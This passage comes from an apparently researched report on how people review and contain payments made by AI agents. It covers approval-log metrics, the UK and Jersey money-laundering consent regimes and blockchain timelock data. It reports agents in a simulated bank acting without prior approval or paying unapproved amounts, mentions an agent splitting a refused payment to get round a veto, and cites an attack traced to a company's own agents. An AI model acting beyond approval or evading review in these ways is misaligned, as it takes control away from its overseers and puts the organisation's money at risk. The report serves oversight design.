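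Based on the published counts, these reviewers would also have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and people refused only six of them. Together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. People should have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. A treasury may therefore gain almost nothing by putting a distracted reviewer behind a good automatic check. A reviewer who saw only a few selected payments might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

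Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which resemble large payments more than routine coding does.

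People who are careful in other parts of their work can still be careless about approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reported, but they are a reason not to assume that a treasurer who reconciles accounts meticulously also reads every approval request.

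### The approval-log test in the Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu and colleagues propose judging human review by what the records show. Their draft for MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, defines an Agent Reliability Profile. This is a testable statement of what one deployed agent may do and under which controls. The draft sorts agents into five levels of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or a defined hazard arises.

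An agent counts as T2 only if its log shows that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. Without that evidence it counts as T3, even if a setting requires approval. The draft also covers whether the request displayed the affected account or file and the consequences of approval, and the quality of a sample of reviews. Outside assessments can't replace this evidence, because only the institution's own logs show how its staff behave.

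The test would catch a reviewer who approves 200 payments in two minutes, but it works less well in less extreme cases. A treasurer may need only five seconds to check a familiar rent payment, and one who leaves a request open while she answers the phone will appear to have studied it for ten minutes. Staff who know that rejections count can refuse a few harmless payments each month to appear careful. Planted errors are harder to game, provided reviewers can't recognise them. According to the draft, its thresholds still need field testing, and staff need protection against punitive use of the data.

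A veto tier can't meet the T2 standard, because some of its payments go out without anyone's approval. The draft's measures for T3 fit it better. They include how long a person takes to acknowledge a request for help, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. The last measure is especially useful for payments, since an agent might submit twenty more while the controller is still reading about the first.

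### What a treasury log should record

A search of research papers for this report found no published approval log from an AI agent that moves a company's money. Banks and companies may hold such logs privately. In Anthropic's study, finance makes up only a few per cent of the agent activity on the company's general programming interface, and the data don't show whether the trades that agents ordered there took place.

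The nearest substitute is the simulated approval queue in *Bank-World*. On nine audited tasks that required approval, four models carried out the financial action in 255 attempts. In 31 of these the agent acted without prior approval, and in another 10 it paid more or less than the approved amount. The rate ranged from none of 67 attempts for Grok to 17 of 64 for Gemini. The agents failed, not the reviewers, but the results show that a treasury has to compare its approval log with the bank's record of what left the account.

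For the reviewers themselves, five records would cover most of what matters.

| What to record | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When the request arrived and when each reviewer first opened it | Time to open | Opening a request doesn't mean reading it |
| When the reviewer answered | Time to decide | A request left open looks like a long review |
| Each veto, the reason, and whether it was correct | Intervention rate and mistaken vetoes | Refusing good payments raises the intervention rate |
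| Each payment released without an answer, and whether anyone had opened it | Lapses by silence | Some reviewers read the request, agree and say nothing |
| Each planted error, and whether anyone stopped it before the window closed | An estimate of q | It covers only the kinds of error planted |

The intervention rate can't be used to judge whether review works without other records, such as how many requests reviewers open in time and how many planted errors they catch. Suppose two treasuries each veto 12 of 1,000 payments, an intervention rate of 1.2%. In the first, reviewers open 950 requests in time and catch 16 of 20 planted errors. In the second, they open 400 and catch 5 of 20. Review works only in the first treasury, although the intervention rates are the same.

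A "no objection" button would let the log distinguish people who agreed from people who never answered. The payment would still go out if nobody pressed the button. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for recording work shared between people and agents, allows a reviewer to approve, reject with a reason, change the proposal, abstain or escalate. For changes, it also records whether the reviewer kept the agent's underlying decision. In a treasury, correcting a payment reference would keep the decision, while choosing a different payee would replace it. Many reference corrections suggest a formatting problem, while many payee changes suggest that the agent shouldn't be choosing payees.

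The log should record exactly what the reviewer saw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 31 of its 290 reports to approval prompts that didn't explain what the action would do. If a treasurer approved "run supplier batch 14" without seeing the account numbers, the main fault is in the request. The log should also link a refused payment to later attempts at the same goal, so that a veto doesn't count as a success if the agent then splits the payment.

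Real fraud is too rare for a quick estimate of q, the share of harmful payments that reviewers catch. If one payment in 1,000 is harmful, a treasury that reviews 500 payments a month would need more than three years to see 20 harmful ones. It could plant 20 errors in a few months, but the estimate would still be rough. If reviewers caught 14, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%.

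Records also have to stay open after the payment leaves, so that staff can add harm they discover later and count the harmful payments that reviewers let through. Discovery can take much longer than any review window. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack of 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to its own agents only on 20 July. A treasury should record when each harmful payment left, when someone noticed it and when someone stopped any further harmful payments. The time from noticing to stopping is the containment time, and the time from payment to noticing shows how much longer the review window would have had to be for someone to notice before the money left.

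## What payment systems with legal review windows show

Some countries have written review windows into law. In the United Kingdom, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can ask the authorities for permission before making it, and may go ahead if they don't answer within seven working days. This is a veto tier. The authorities publish yearly counts of requests and refusals.

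### The British consent regime

A British bank risks prosecution for money laundering if it moves money that it suspects is criminal. It can protect itself by sending a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency and asking for a "defence against money laundering", or DAML, for a particular payment. A specialist unit at the agency can grant or refuse the request. If it does neither by the deadline, the bank still gets the defence.

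According to the Home Office's *Circular 008/2018* (2018), the seven working days start on the first working day after the request. If a bank sends a request on Friday 2 October 2026, day one is Monday 5 October and day seven is Tuesday 13 October. Because weekends don't count, a criminal gains nothing by moving money on a Friday evening. But Wiles, in a summary of newer guidance, counts the day of submission as day one, which would end the window one working day earlier. A bank whose software used the wrong start date could pay before it had a defence.

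If the agency refuses, a 31-day moratorium begins, during which the bank has no defence if it makes the payment. Investigators can use this time to gather evidence and ask a court to freeze the money. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2020) explains that courts can extend the moratorium by 31 days at a time, for up to 186 days after the first 31, or about seven months in total. Once the moratorium ends, the bank may pay unless a court has frozen the money.

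Extending the wait to a month or more only for refused payments works better than one long window for every payment, because most payments then wait only a few days. A treasury could do the same by letting a reviewer extend a four-hour window to a two-day hold. The payment would still go out after two days unless someone found a reason to block it.

Requests for permission have to be nearly as exact as the payments in EBL-Core. The National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) asks for the value, date and destination of the payment. The agency won't consider a request for permission to take either of two alternative actions, and it recommends that permission for a series of payments cover no more than 12 months.

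Under this regime, as in any veto tier, a payment can also go ahead because an objection was lost. The agency strongly recommends that banks use shared inboxes so that they don't miss its decisions, according to TLT's *Updated NCA SARs Best Practice Guidance (Nov 2025)*, a law firm's summary. A bank that missed an emailed refusal might assume there was none and pay after seven days. The same can happen in a treasury system if a reviewer presses "object" while the connection is down. The system should hold payments whenever it can't confirm that objections are getting through.

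### How often the agency refuses

The National Crime Agency refused 2,881 of 57,081 requests (about 5%) between April 2023 and March 2024, according to its *SARs Annual Report*. A year earlier, it refused 1,995 of 74,431 (about 3%). Decisions took 3.11 days on average in both years. AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026) puts the average for 2024–25 at 2.8 days.

Most of the increase in refusals came from payments that the agency held and then released, so the higher refusal rate doesn't mean that it found many more criminal payments. Of the 2,881 refusals, 1,797 led investigators to freeze or take money, and the agency later granted 906. It doesn't report what happened to the other 178. A year earlier, investigators froze or took money after 1,659 refusals, and the agency later granted 72. Refusals rose by 886 in total, while later grants rose by 834 and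 refusals that led to money being frozen or taken rose by 138. The agency attributes the increase to investigators making more use of the first 31 days to look into a case.

The intervention rate for 2023–24 depends on what counts as an intervention. It is 5.0% if every refusal counts, 3.5% if requests that were refused but later granted are excluded, and 3.1% if only cases with frozen or seized money count. A treasury that lets reviewers extend a window should record the outcome of each hold separately, or its intervention rate will rise whenever reviewers become more hesitant.

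The holds did produce new information. In 1,804 of the refused cases, the agency knew of no earlier investigation, and 976 of these (54%) still ended with frozen or forfeited money. Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes new SARs Reporter Booklet* (2024) describes a case in which a firm discovered forged identity documents and asked to close the customer's account. Investigators found that the customer had used several identities to claim benefits, set up companies and launder money, and a court restrained more than £30,000. Seven working days give an official enough time to look up a name in other records, but a four-hour window may not.

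### What a refusal or a silence proves

A refusal doesn't prove that a payment was harmful. The SRA's *SARs regime good practice FAQ*, older guidance from the regulator of solicitors, explains that in most cases the agency should refuse only if investigators are already seeking to restrain the money or are likely to. The number of refusals therefore depends partly on how many investigators are free. Some refusals may not reflect a suspicion of crime. Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights Key SAR and DAML Trends for 2023-2024* (2025) notes that the agency doesn't clearly define "refusal", and assumes that it includes requests with too little information.

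A granted request doesn't prove the money was clean, either. Investigators kept £240.1 million from suspected criminals through these requests in 2023–24, and about £49.7 million of that came from requests the agency had granted. Nobody knows how much criminal money went through unnoticed, so the data give an intervention rate but no estimate of q, the share of harmful payments that reviewers catch.

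The figures also don't show how often a request went through because the agency didn't reply. The National Crime Agency lists 10,419 "express" grants, 18% of all requests. Excluding those and the refusals, 43,781 requests (77%) have no stated outcome. The agency probably answered some of these, closed others as incomplete and let the notice period run out on the rest. The Home Office's *DAML (Defence Against Money Laundering Suspicious Activity Reports) Review* (2023) states that businesses regularly wait the full seven working days.

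The average decision time of 3.11 days may put an upper limit on the share of requests that went unanswered. If the average is in working days and counts each unanswered request as seven days, at most 44% went unanswered, because a larger share would push it above 3.11. If the average covers only answered requests, it sets no limit.

### Flagged payments and full-time reviewers

The British refusal rate is far higher than a treasury should expect for ordinary payments, because the agency reviews only payments that somebody already suspects. TLT describes the legal test for suspicion as a possibility that is "more than fanciful", and very few supplier payments would meet even that low standard.

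This selection makes review much more worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, one in 1,000 payments in the queue was harmful, and reviewers had to stop 14% of the harmful ones to cover the cost of the window. If 3% were harmful, they would have to stop only about 0.5% of them. A treasury could therefore gain a lot by having software choose which payments to review. But reviewers can stop only the harmful payments that the software flags. If it flags 60% of them and reviewers stop 80% of those, the system stops 48% of all harmful payments.

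The agency's reviewers also do this work full-time. The Home Office describes reviewing the requests and passing them to investigators as the team's primary task. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* for 2024–25 list 57,214 requests through the current online portal and 452 through the old one, a total of 57,666, or roughly 230 per working day. The current portal received between 4,361 and 5,400 requests each month, a flow steady enough for the agency to plan its staffing. A treasurer has other duties, and a malfunctioning AI agent could send her a month's worth of requests in a few minutes.

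### Raising the threshold for review

In January 2023, the British government also reduced the number of small payments that need review, by raising from £250 to £1,000 the value below which banks and payment firms can operate a customer's account without a request. Requests had risen by 81% in a single year, to 62,408 in 2019–20, but only 1,062 led to action against the money. The Home Office had considered a £3,000 threshold but judged it too risky because investigators would lose more chances to stop payments.

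Requests fell, and court orders and similar measures rose. The 2021–22 figures use the National Crime Agency's count of orders and the number of requests in Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023). The 2024–25 count of orders comes from IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners.

| Year to March | Requests | Orders to freeze, restrain or forfeit money | Orders per 100 requests |
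|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 83,000 | 1,190 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 74,431 | 1,639 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 57,081 | 1,785 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 57,666 | 2,048 | 3.6 |

This fits the earlier example of the treasurer with an hour a day, since reviewers with fewer small cases have more time for the rest. But a levy introduced in April 2023 also paid for nearly 400 additional investigators, analysts and other staff, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Requests had also been falling before the new threshold, from a peak of about 105,000 in the year to March 2021. The table is consistent with a benefit from reviewing fewer small payments, but it can't separate that benefit from the effect of more staff. In July 2025 the government raised the threshold again, to the £3,000 it had earlier considered too risky.

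The amount of money stopped is a poor measure of how well the reviewers did. In 2023–24, only 54 of the 1,797 successful cases involved £500,000 or more, but they made up half of the £183.5 million at stake. A year later, investigators stopped a record £382.6 million, 59% more than the year before. A single request accounted for over £103 million of that, and without it the increase would have been about 16%. A treasury that judged its reviewers by the money they stopped could reach opposite conclusions depending on whether one large fraud fell in the period.

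### Jersey's approval gate

Jersey, a self-governing island with a large financial industry, has a similar procedure with the opposite default. According to Comsure's *JFIU Consent Regime FAQs* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the official guidance, silence from the island's financial intelligence unit does not count as consent, and a request worded "unless you object" is invalid. Jersey therefore has an approval gate, as does neighbouring Guernsey, where Mourant's *FIU issues guidance on Guernsey’s consent regime* confirms that firms can't treat silence as consent.

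Jersey's financial intelligence unit received 2,607 consent requests in 2025, granted 76% and withheld consent for 14%, according to Comsure's *Key Takeaways from FIU Jersey's 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The remaining 10% probably includes requests that had too little information, needed no consent or were withdrawn by the firm. Requests that needed no consent or were withdrawn made up 4.3% of the first-quarter total, according to Comsure's *The JERSEY FIU Q1 2025 Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) statistics* (2025).

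Jersey withholds consent almost three times as often as the National Crime Agency refuses it, but the different defaults for when the authority doesn't reply may not be the reason. Jersey and the UK have different kinds of customers, and firms that manage trusts and companies send a large share of Jersey's requests. Jersey's rate also rose from 10.4% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19.8% in the third, according to Comsure's *JFIU quarterly SAR statistics report for Q3 2025*, although its default stayed the same.

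Refusing consent also places fewer demands on officials in Jersey than in Britain. In Britain, investigators have 31 days after a refusal to obtain a court order or an extension. Jersey's law sets no limit on how long the unit may withhold consent and doesn't require it to explain why, so officials have little reason to release a doubtful payment. Comsure's *Jersey courts criticise no consent regime again* quotes a lawyer who describes money in this position as "informally frozen".

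An approval gate in a treasury can cause the same problem. If a controller can leave a supplier's payment blocked without giving a reason, the supplier can't answer the suspicion. The company could make each refusal expire after a few days unless the controller records what she found. After a refusal expires, the payment could go to a second person for review instead of being released automatically as it is under the British rule.

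Jersey's experience shows that a gate can be fast if it has dedicated staff. The unit responds to requests in less than two days on average, compared with 2.8 days in Britain. But it handles only about ten requests per working day, so its speed may be due more to its lighter workload than to the rule.

### Holds by banks and brokers

In the British consent regime, a public authority decides whether to object. Other rules let the firm handling the money hold it back on its own judgement.

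The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gave British banks the power to delay suspicious payments. A bank must normally complete a domestic transfer by the end of the business day after it receives the instruction. It can now take until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster is behind the payment and needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It normally has to tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, whereas in the consent regime, telling the customer about the request could be a crime. Speaking to the customer may reveal within minutes that a caller told her to move her savings to a "safe account".

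The bank also has to cover interest or charges that the customer incurs because of the delay. It therefore pays part of c, the cost of delaying a good payment in the break-even formula. This discourages it from holding payments on weak grounds.

FINRA, the organisation that supervises brokerage firms in the United States, has a similar rule, Rule 2165. It lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a securities trade if the firm reasonably believes someone is financially exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or an adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its internal review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. Within two business days, the firm must notify the people authorised to act on the account and any trusted contact the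 customer has named, unless it suspects them of the exploitation.

Like the British moratorium, the American hold becomes harder to justify as it gets longer. The rule permits holds but doesn't require them, so a firm that fails to notice the exploitation sends the money as usual.

Both holds start only after a person or software flags a payment as suspicious, unlike a veto tier in which every payment above a certain amount waits. They can't help if the first warning comes after the money has left. A treasury that relies on such holds for instant payments would therefore need to finish checking each payment before the system releases it.

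Neither rule appears to have regular public counts of holds and their outcomes like those for the British consent regime. Without such counts, we can't tell how often the firms use their powers or how many held payments turn out to be fraudulent.

### Positive pay

Positive pay, the cheque-matching service described earlier, is closer to treasury work than any of these rules, because the reviewer is a company employee who has other duties and only a few hours to decide.

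Here too, software reduces the number of decisions. A company that writes 1,000 cheques a month might have to look at only the five whose amount or number differs from its list. But the comparison only catches fraud that creates a mismatch. If a false invoice persuades the company to write a cheque to a fraudster, the cheque matches the list and the bank pays it without asking anyone. The same problem would arise if an AI agent both made the payments and supplied the list, because a manipulated agent would put the same wrong details in both. The list has to come from a source that the agent can't change, such as the purchasing department's records.

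Banks publish their cutoffs and defaults but don't appear to publish how often customers answer in time. Their records could test the earlier suggestion that people respond more often when silence blocks a payment than when it releases one. NBH Bank and HBT Bank have the same deadline but opposite defaults, though a difference in their response rates might only reflect different customers or alerts. Old National sets the default for each business, so it could get better evidence by comparing how often the same company answered before and after its default changed.

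## What blockchain incident data show about speed

Public blockchains record the time of every transfer, so researchers can measure how quickly people stop a theft. Many blockchain treasuries also use versions of the delayed and veto tiers.

### How a timelock holds and releases an action

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that manages money and software on a blockchain by voting, usually with tokens that anyone can buy. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), cites an estimate that these organisations hold more than $30 billion in total. Whoever wins a vote may be able to spend the treasury, so many DAOs enforce a delay, called a timelock, between the vote and the spending.

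*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (Messias, Pahari and colleagues, 2023) describes how changes are made at Compound, a lending service. A new proposal waits about two days before voting opens, and voting lasts about three days. If the proposal passes, anyone can ask the program to check the result and queue the action in a timelock, where everyone can see it. The action can execute without further approval after at least two more days, which makes the timelock a delayed tier. The whole process takes about a week.

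People who see a harmful action in the queue can try to cancel it or withdraw their own money before it executes. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (2024) gives withdrawal as a reason for timelocks and classes an administrator's power to change a contract without one as a defect. A company can't withdraw from its own treasury in this way, so a delay helps it only if someone cancels the payment.

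Some DAOs also appoint a guardian, often a multi-signature wallet, which acts only when enough of its key-holders sign. Depending on its powers, a guardian can cancel a queued action or pause a running program, for example by suspending withdrawals. Pausing helps against thefts that never entered the queue. Feichtinger and colleagues warn that a guardian can also block any decision, and that a badly built one may gain access to the treasury.

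DAOs differ in whether an action goes ahead when nobody objects. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half hold their votes outside the blockchain, and in most of these a few trusted key-holders must carry out the result, so they can stop a proposal by doing nothing, as at an approval gate. The other half vote on the blockchain, where a proposal that passes can nearly always execute unless someone cancels it.

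### Thefts that finish in one transaction

A blockchain transaction can contain many steps, and either all of them take effect or none does. This makes flash loans possible, in which someone borrows a large sum without collateral and repays it within the same transaction. An attacker can take out a flash loan, use it to exploit a flaw, keep the proceeds and repay the loan before anyone can react, as happened in the 2022 theft of about $182 million from Beanstalk.

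Pausing the program after a theft can't recover any of the money, even if the guardian responds within a minute. Elem and Talmon recommend the fastest responders for attacks of this kind, but speed helps only if the attacker needs further transactions, perhaps to rob other accounts or move the proceeds. After attackers emptied one Cork Protocol market in May 2025, its team limited further losses by pausing the remaining markets within about an hour.

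A delay can stop a single-transaction theft only if it comes before execution. A timelock delays only the actions that go through its queue, typically votes and administrative changes. Deposits, trades and withdrawals usually execute immediately, and attackers can exploit those too. A treasury with a four-hour window for new suppliers has the same gap if a thief can send money through the immediate tier.

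### How quickly people contained thefts

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. In 601 of them, an emergency power such as a pause or a freeze could in theory have helped. The others include economic collapses and frauds by a project's own founders. Someone used an emergency power in 130 of the 601 cases, or about 22%. These 130 cases account for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion in losses, so people intervened mainly in the largest thefts. Some of the projects may have had no emergency power, so the 22% doesn't measure inattention.

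For 52 interventions, Elem and Talmon could verify the timing and the result.

| Who intervened | Cases | Median containment time | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated councils | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Full votes | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

One person can act before a committee has assembled. Liqwid, a lending service, lets its core team stop activity with a single signature and expects this to take 5 to 15 minutes. When Radiant Capital was attacked in October 2024, a council had to pause the service on several blockchains. It finished 114 minutes after the theft began, and the attackers took about $50 million.

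These medians exclude the time before detection, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert. They are therefore estimates of the containment time R in the earlier formula for a continuing theft, not of the detection time D. Detection can take days. The 2022 theft of $625 million from the Ronin Bridge went undetected for six.

The times also varied widely. Elem and Talmon also group the cases by how much the responders shut down. The median time was 90 minutes when they froze particular accounts or functions and 114 minutes when they stopped a whole service or blockchain. Key-holders handled nearly three-quarters of all the cases, so many of their responses probably took much longer than half an hour.

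For a treasury, these times make the 15-minute delay in the WAIaaS example look short. Even if an alarm sounded the moment a bad payment entered the queue, the payment would leave in half the time key-holders typically needed. If containment took 90 minutes, a four-hour window would leave two and a half hours for detection. Cancelling one payment should be easier than pausing a lending service, so a treasurer at her desk might be faster. But she might also be asleep when the alarm sounds, and a company that sets its delay to the median response time will be too late about half the time.

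The narrower interventions had an average success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for the broad ones, and a median of 25.8%, compared with 10.0%. This gives some support for letting a treasurer freeze one agent or supplier before stopping every payment, although the cases differ in other ways.

### Why the slowest group scores highest

Containment success appears to be the share of the money that responders saved or recovered in each case. Thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and validators, the operators who process transactions, froze $162 million of it. That is about 74%, close to the 73% that Elem and Talmon give for the case. So the 38.0% for key-holders probably means that they saved an average of 38% of the money per case, rather than that 38% of their attempts worked.

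The 87.8% for full votes is the average of five very different cases.

| Case | Success | What collective approval did |
|---|---|---|
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | 100% | Recovered money that an earlier measure had frozen |
| Sui and Cetus, 2025 | 73% | Authorised the return of money that validators had frozen |
| MakerDAO, 2023 | 100% | Changed risk settings when a digital dollar lost its fixed price |
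| VeChain, 2019 | 66% | Authorised validators to block certain addresses after a theft |
| Ethereum, 2016 | 100% | Changed the blockchain to undo a theft |

In the Gnosis and Sui cases, a fast freeze held the money and the vote came later. On Sui, validators refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses, and 90.9% of the voting stake later approved the recovery. Both cases count as slow interventions, but there would have been no money to return if the validators had waited for the vote before freezing it.

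The selection of cases for this group also favours votes, because a community has little reason to spend a month voting on how to recover money that is already gone. Elem and Talmon don't count Euler Finance as a vote, because it had no immediate way to stop the theft of $197 million in March 2023 and got the money back through negotiation. Adding one case in which a vote saved nothing would lower the average from 87.8% to 73.2%. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the high score reflects recovery more than containment.

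The gap between councils and key-holders is also hard to interpret, because there are only nine council cases and councils may have handled thefts that were easier to contain. A fair test would compare fast and slow responses to similar thefts. Elem and Talmon do report that faster interventions preserved more value across the 52 cases, which contradicts the idea that slowness itself helps.

A company can also expect to recover less than these scores suggest. After an attack in November 2025, StakeWise recovered $20.7 million by destroying tokens in the thief's wallet and issuing replacements to its own DAO, but a company can't cancel and reissue the money in a settled bank payment.

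### Powers that expire or don't reach the theft

StakeWise's tokens were part of a larger theft from Balancer, a blockchain exchange. Balancer's team could pause its pools, the shared funds that customers trade against, but only for a fixed period after launch. This limit reassured customers that nobody could interfere with the pools indefinitely. When attackers found a flaw in November 2025, the period had ended for an older group of pools, so the team could not stop the theft there. A newer group could still be paused, and a pause contained the loss there after the monitoring company Hypernative detected the attack.

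The two groups are a useful comparison because they faced the same attack and had the same team. The older pools lacked a working pause, which a faster team could not have made up for. Elem and Talmon are less clear about what triggered the successful pause. They credit the team in the text but call the pause an "auto-pause" in a table, so the case can't show whether a person was quick enough. They recommend letting the power to pause expire only after the code passes specific security checks, and requiring regular renewal of the guardians' mandate.

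A treasury could have a similar gap without anyone noticing. If the controller's permission to cancel payments lapses when she changes jobs, the queue will still show a four-hour window and a cancel button that no longer works for her. Having her try to cancel a harmless test payment each month would reveal the problem.

A freeze can also miss part of the money. After the same Balancer attack, Sonic Labs froze suspected addresses on its blockchain within two hours. But the freeze blocked only direct transfers, so the attacker could still authorise transfers by another method. According to Elem and Talmon, 78.5% of the funds were lost.

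*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief took about $70 million in tokens from UPCX, a payment service, on 1 April 2025. Customers had to wait to withdraw money, but administrators could change the software immediately. The thief gained control of an administrator's wallet, removed the delay and withdrew the tokens in one transaction. The paper gives the withdrawal delay as 24 to 72 hours in one place and seven days in another. Either would have given staff at least a day to notice the attack if it had also applied to administrators.

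As in the earlier example of a thief who removes the review window, the protection depends on the fastest route to the money. If ordinary payments wait w hours, a rule change takes effect after c hours, and payments under the new rule wait w′ hours, then

effective delay = min(w, c + w′).

At UPCX, c and w′ were both zero, so the effective delay was zero regardless of w. UPCX later decided to require five of nine key-holders to approve administrative actions, which also stops a thief who controls only one wallet.

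Other organisations have left similar routes open. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) found 555 governance contracts with privileged functions that the DAO's voting process didn't control. Some of these functions may be harmless, so the count doesn't show how many treasuries a thief could empty this way. A company can check its own system by listing every login that can move money or change a rule, and working out the shortest time each would need to do so.

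### How long the delays are

Many DAOs that could delay execution don't. Of the 24 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample that vote on the blockchain, nine release a successful proposal immediately. The rest wait between one and three days. A smaller study, *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023), found timelocks in three of ten DAOs. None of the DAOs that relied on a multi-signature wallet had a timelock, perhaps because they considered the required signatures enough protection.

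Where a delay exists, it is most often two days, by a wide margin. Feichtinger and colleagues list delays for 18 DAOs as of March 2024. Their delay column is labelled in blocks, but the figures make sense only as seconds, since Compound's two-day timelock appears as 172,800.

| Delay | Number of DAOs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One day | 2 |
| Two days | 12 |
| Three days | 2 |
| Seven days | 1 |

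Copying probably explains much of this agreement. Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin all use governance software based on Compound's, and all three have its two-day delay. The delay's popularity is therefore poor evidence that anyone calculated it to be the right length. Two days is well over the time a key-holder or council typically takes to respond, but too short for Compound's members to make and pass a new proposal.

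Two days may also be too long for many supplier payments. A DAO's proposals change software or spend large sums and come up perhaps once a week, so delaying each one does little harm. A DAO proposal is more like a change to a treasury's payment limits or list of approved payees than like a supplier payment.

### How often anyone cancels

Few proposals are cancelled once they reach the timelock. According to Messias and colleagues, Compound queued 105 proposals between March 2020 and November 2022, of which 101 were executed and four were cancelled. That is a cancellation rate of 3.8% (95% interval about 1.5% to 9.4%). Uniswap executed all 14 proposals it queued, but with so few, even a true cancellation rate of 20% would be compatible with that result. At Aave, another lending service, nine proposals were cancelled after passing.

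Of Compound's 17 cancelled proposals, 13 were withdrawn before they were queued: 11 before voting ended and two after. A treasury that counted only vetoes in the final window would likewise miss payments that staff corrected earlier.

A proposal can be cancelled even when no reviewer has caught an attack. At Compound, proposers could withdraw their own proposals, and anyone else could cancel one if its proposer no longer held enough voting power. Pahari and colleagues mention bugs and market changes as reasons to cancel. Some harmful changes still took effect, including one in 2021 with a bug that cost Compound about $50 million.

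Attacks are a better test of whether guardians matter. Pahari and colleagues examined ten attacks in which someone acquired enough voting tokens to try to pass a harmful proposal. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. One of the five successful attacks was on Yuan Finance, which also had a guardian, but the guardian didn't cancel the proposal. This suggests that a guardian helps a great deal, but ten cases is a small sample, and DAOs with guardians may be better run in other ways.

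An attack on Indexed Finance in November 2023 shows that a power to cancel can go unused even when everyone has it. The attacker bought tokens, made a proposal to take over the treasury and then sold the tokens while voting was still open. That left him with too little voting power to protect the proposal, so anyone could have cancelled it. Feichtinger and colleagues report that nobody did, although members narrowly defeated it in the vote. Since members were alert to the proposal, perhaps they didn't know about the cancel power, or each assumed that someone else would use it. Asking a named reviewer to decide would at least have removed the second problem.

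### Automatic checks before execution

Software can test a transaction before it executes, without waiting for a person. The Phylax Credible Layer, which Elem and Talmon describe, lets a blockchain service set conditions that must always hold. A lending service might specify that no single transaction can turn a healthy loan into one that lenders may seize. The sequencer, the operator that orders transactions, simulates each one and drops any that would break a condition. The blockchain Linea added this system in January 2026, and early users have each written between one and six conditions.

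This works against a theft in one transaction because the check runs before the money moves. A treasury could use similar rules, such as "never let the payroll account fall below next week's wages", and the program would block any payment that broke them, at any hour.

Other checks restrict timing. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024) describes rules that stop a sender from depositing and withdrawing within the same block (a batch of transactions recorded together), or that require a minimum number of blocks between two uses of the same function. The rationale is that ordinary customers rarely act twice within a few seconds, while attackers often repeat an action in a loop. This applies less well to AI agents, which may have good reason to pay forty suppliers in a few seconds. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (2024) adds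 that such limits can make it harder for blockchain services to work together.

Elem and Talmon credit the Phylax system with "zero false positives by construction". This is true only in the sense that the system blocks nothing except what its written conditions forbid. A badly written condition will block good transactions too. The payroll rule above would stop wages on payday unless it exempted them. The system also depends on the sequencer's operator to enforce the conditions, so someone who controls the operator might be able to turn them off.

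For a treasury, missing a bad payment is more worrying than blocking a good one. An automatic check can catch only what its author thought to forbid, and a false invoice with a plausible amount and an approved payee may break no rule. Elem and Talmon report which services have adopted the checks, but not how many attacks the checks have stopped or how many good transactions they have blocked. There is a good argument that these checks are faster than people, but not yet evidence that they prevent more losses overall.

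Eyal and Sirer, as summarised by Feichtinger and colleagues, propose delaying outgoing transfers for a period such as 24 hours, during which software can reverse them if too much money is leaving or if the outflow doesn't match what came in. Because such rules are hard to get right, a majority of members can also reverse a transfer. In a treasury, the software could compare each queued payment with new purchasing records throughout the four-hour window and cancel any that no longer matched. The treasurer could then focus on the payments that passed the checks but went to a new supplier.

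## Eight financial incidents in which review was absent, late, ignored or used

Blockchain data show how long people took to stop a theft, but seldom what they saw or why they hesitated. Regulators' orders and court papers sometimes give those details minute by minute. The eight incidents below include trading errors, a mistaken bank payment, thefts and a disputed vote. In each, someone had a chance to prevent or limit the harm.

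| Incident | Sum | Time in which someone could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
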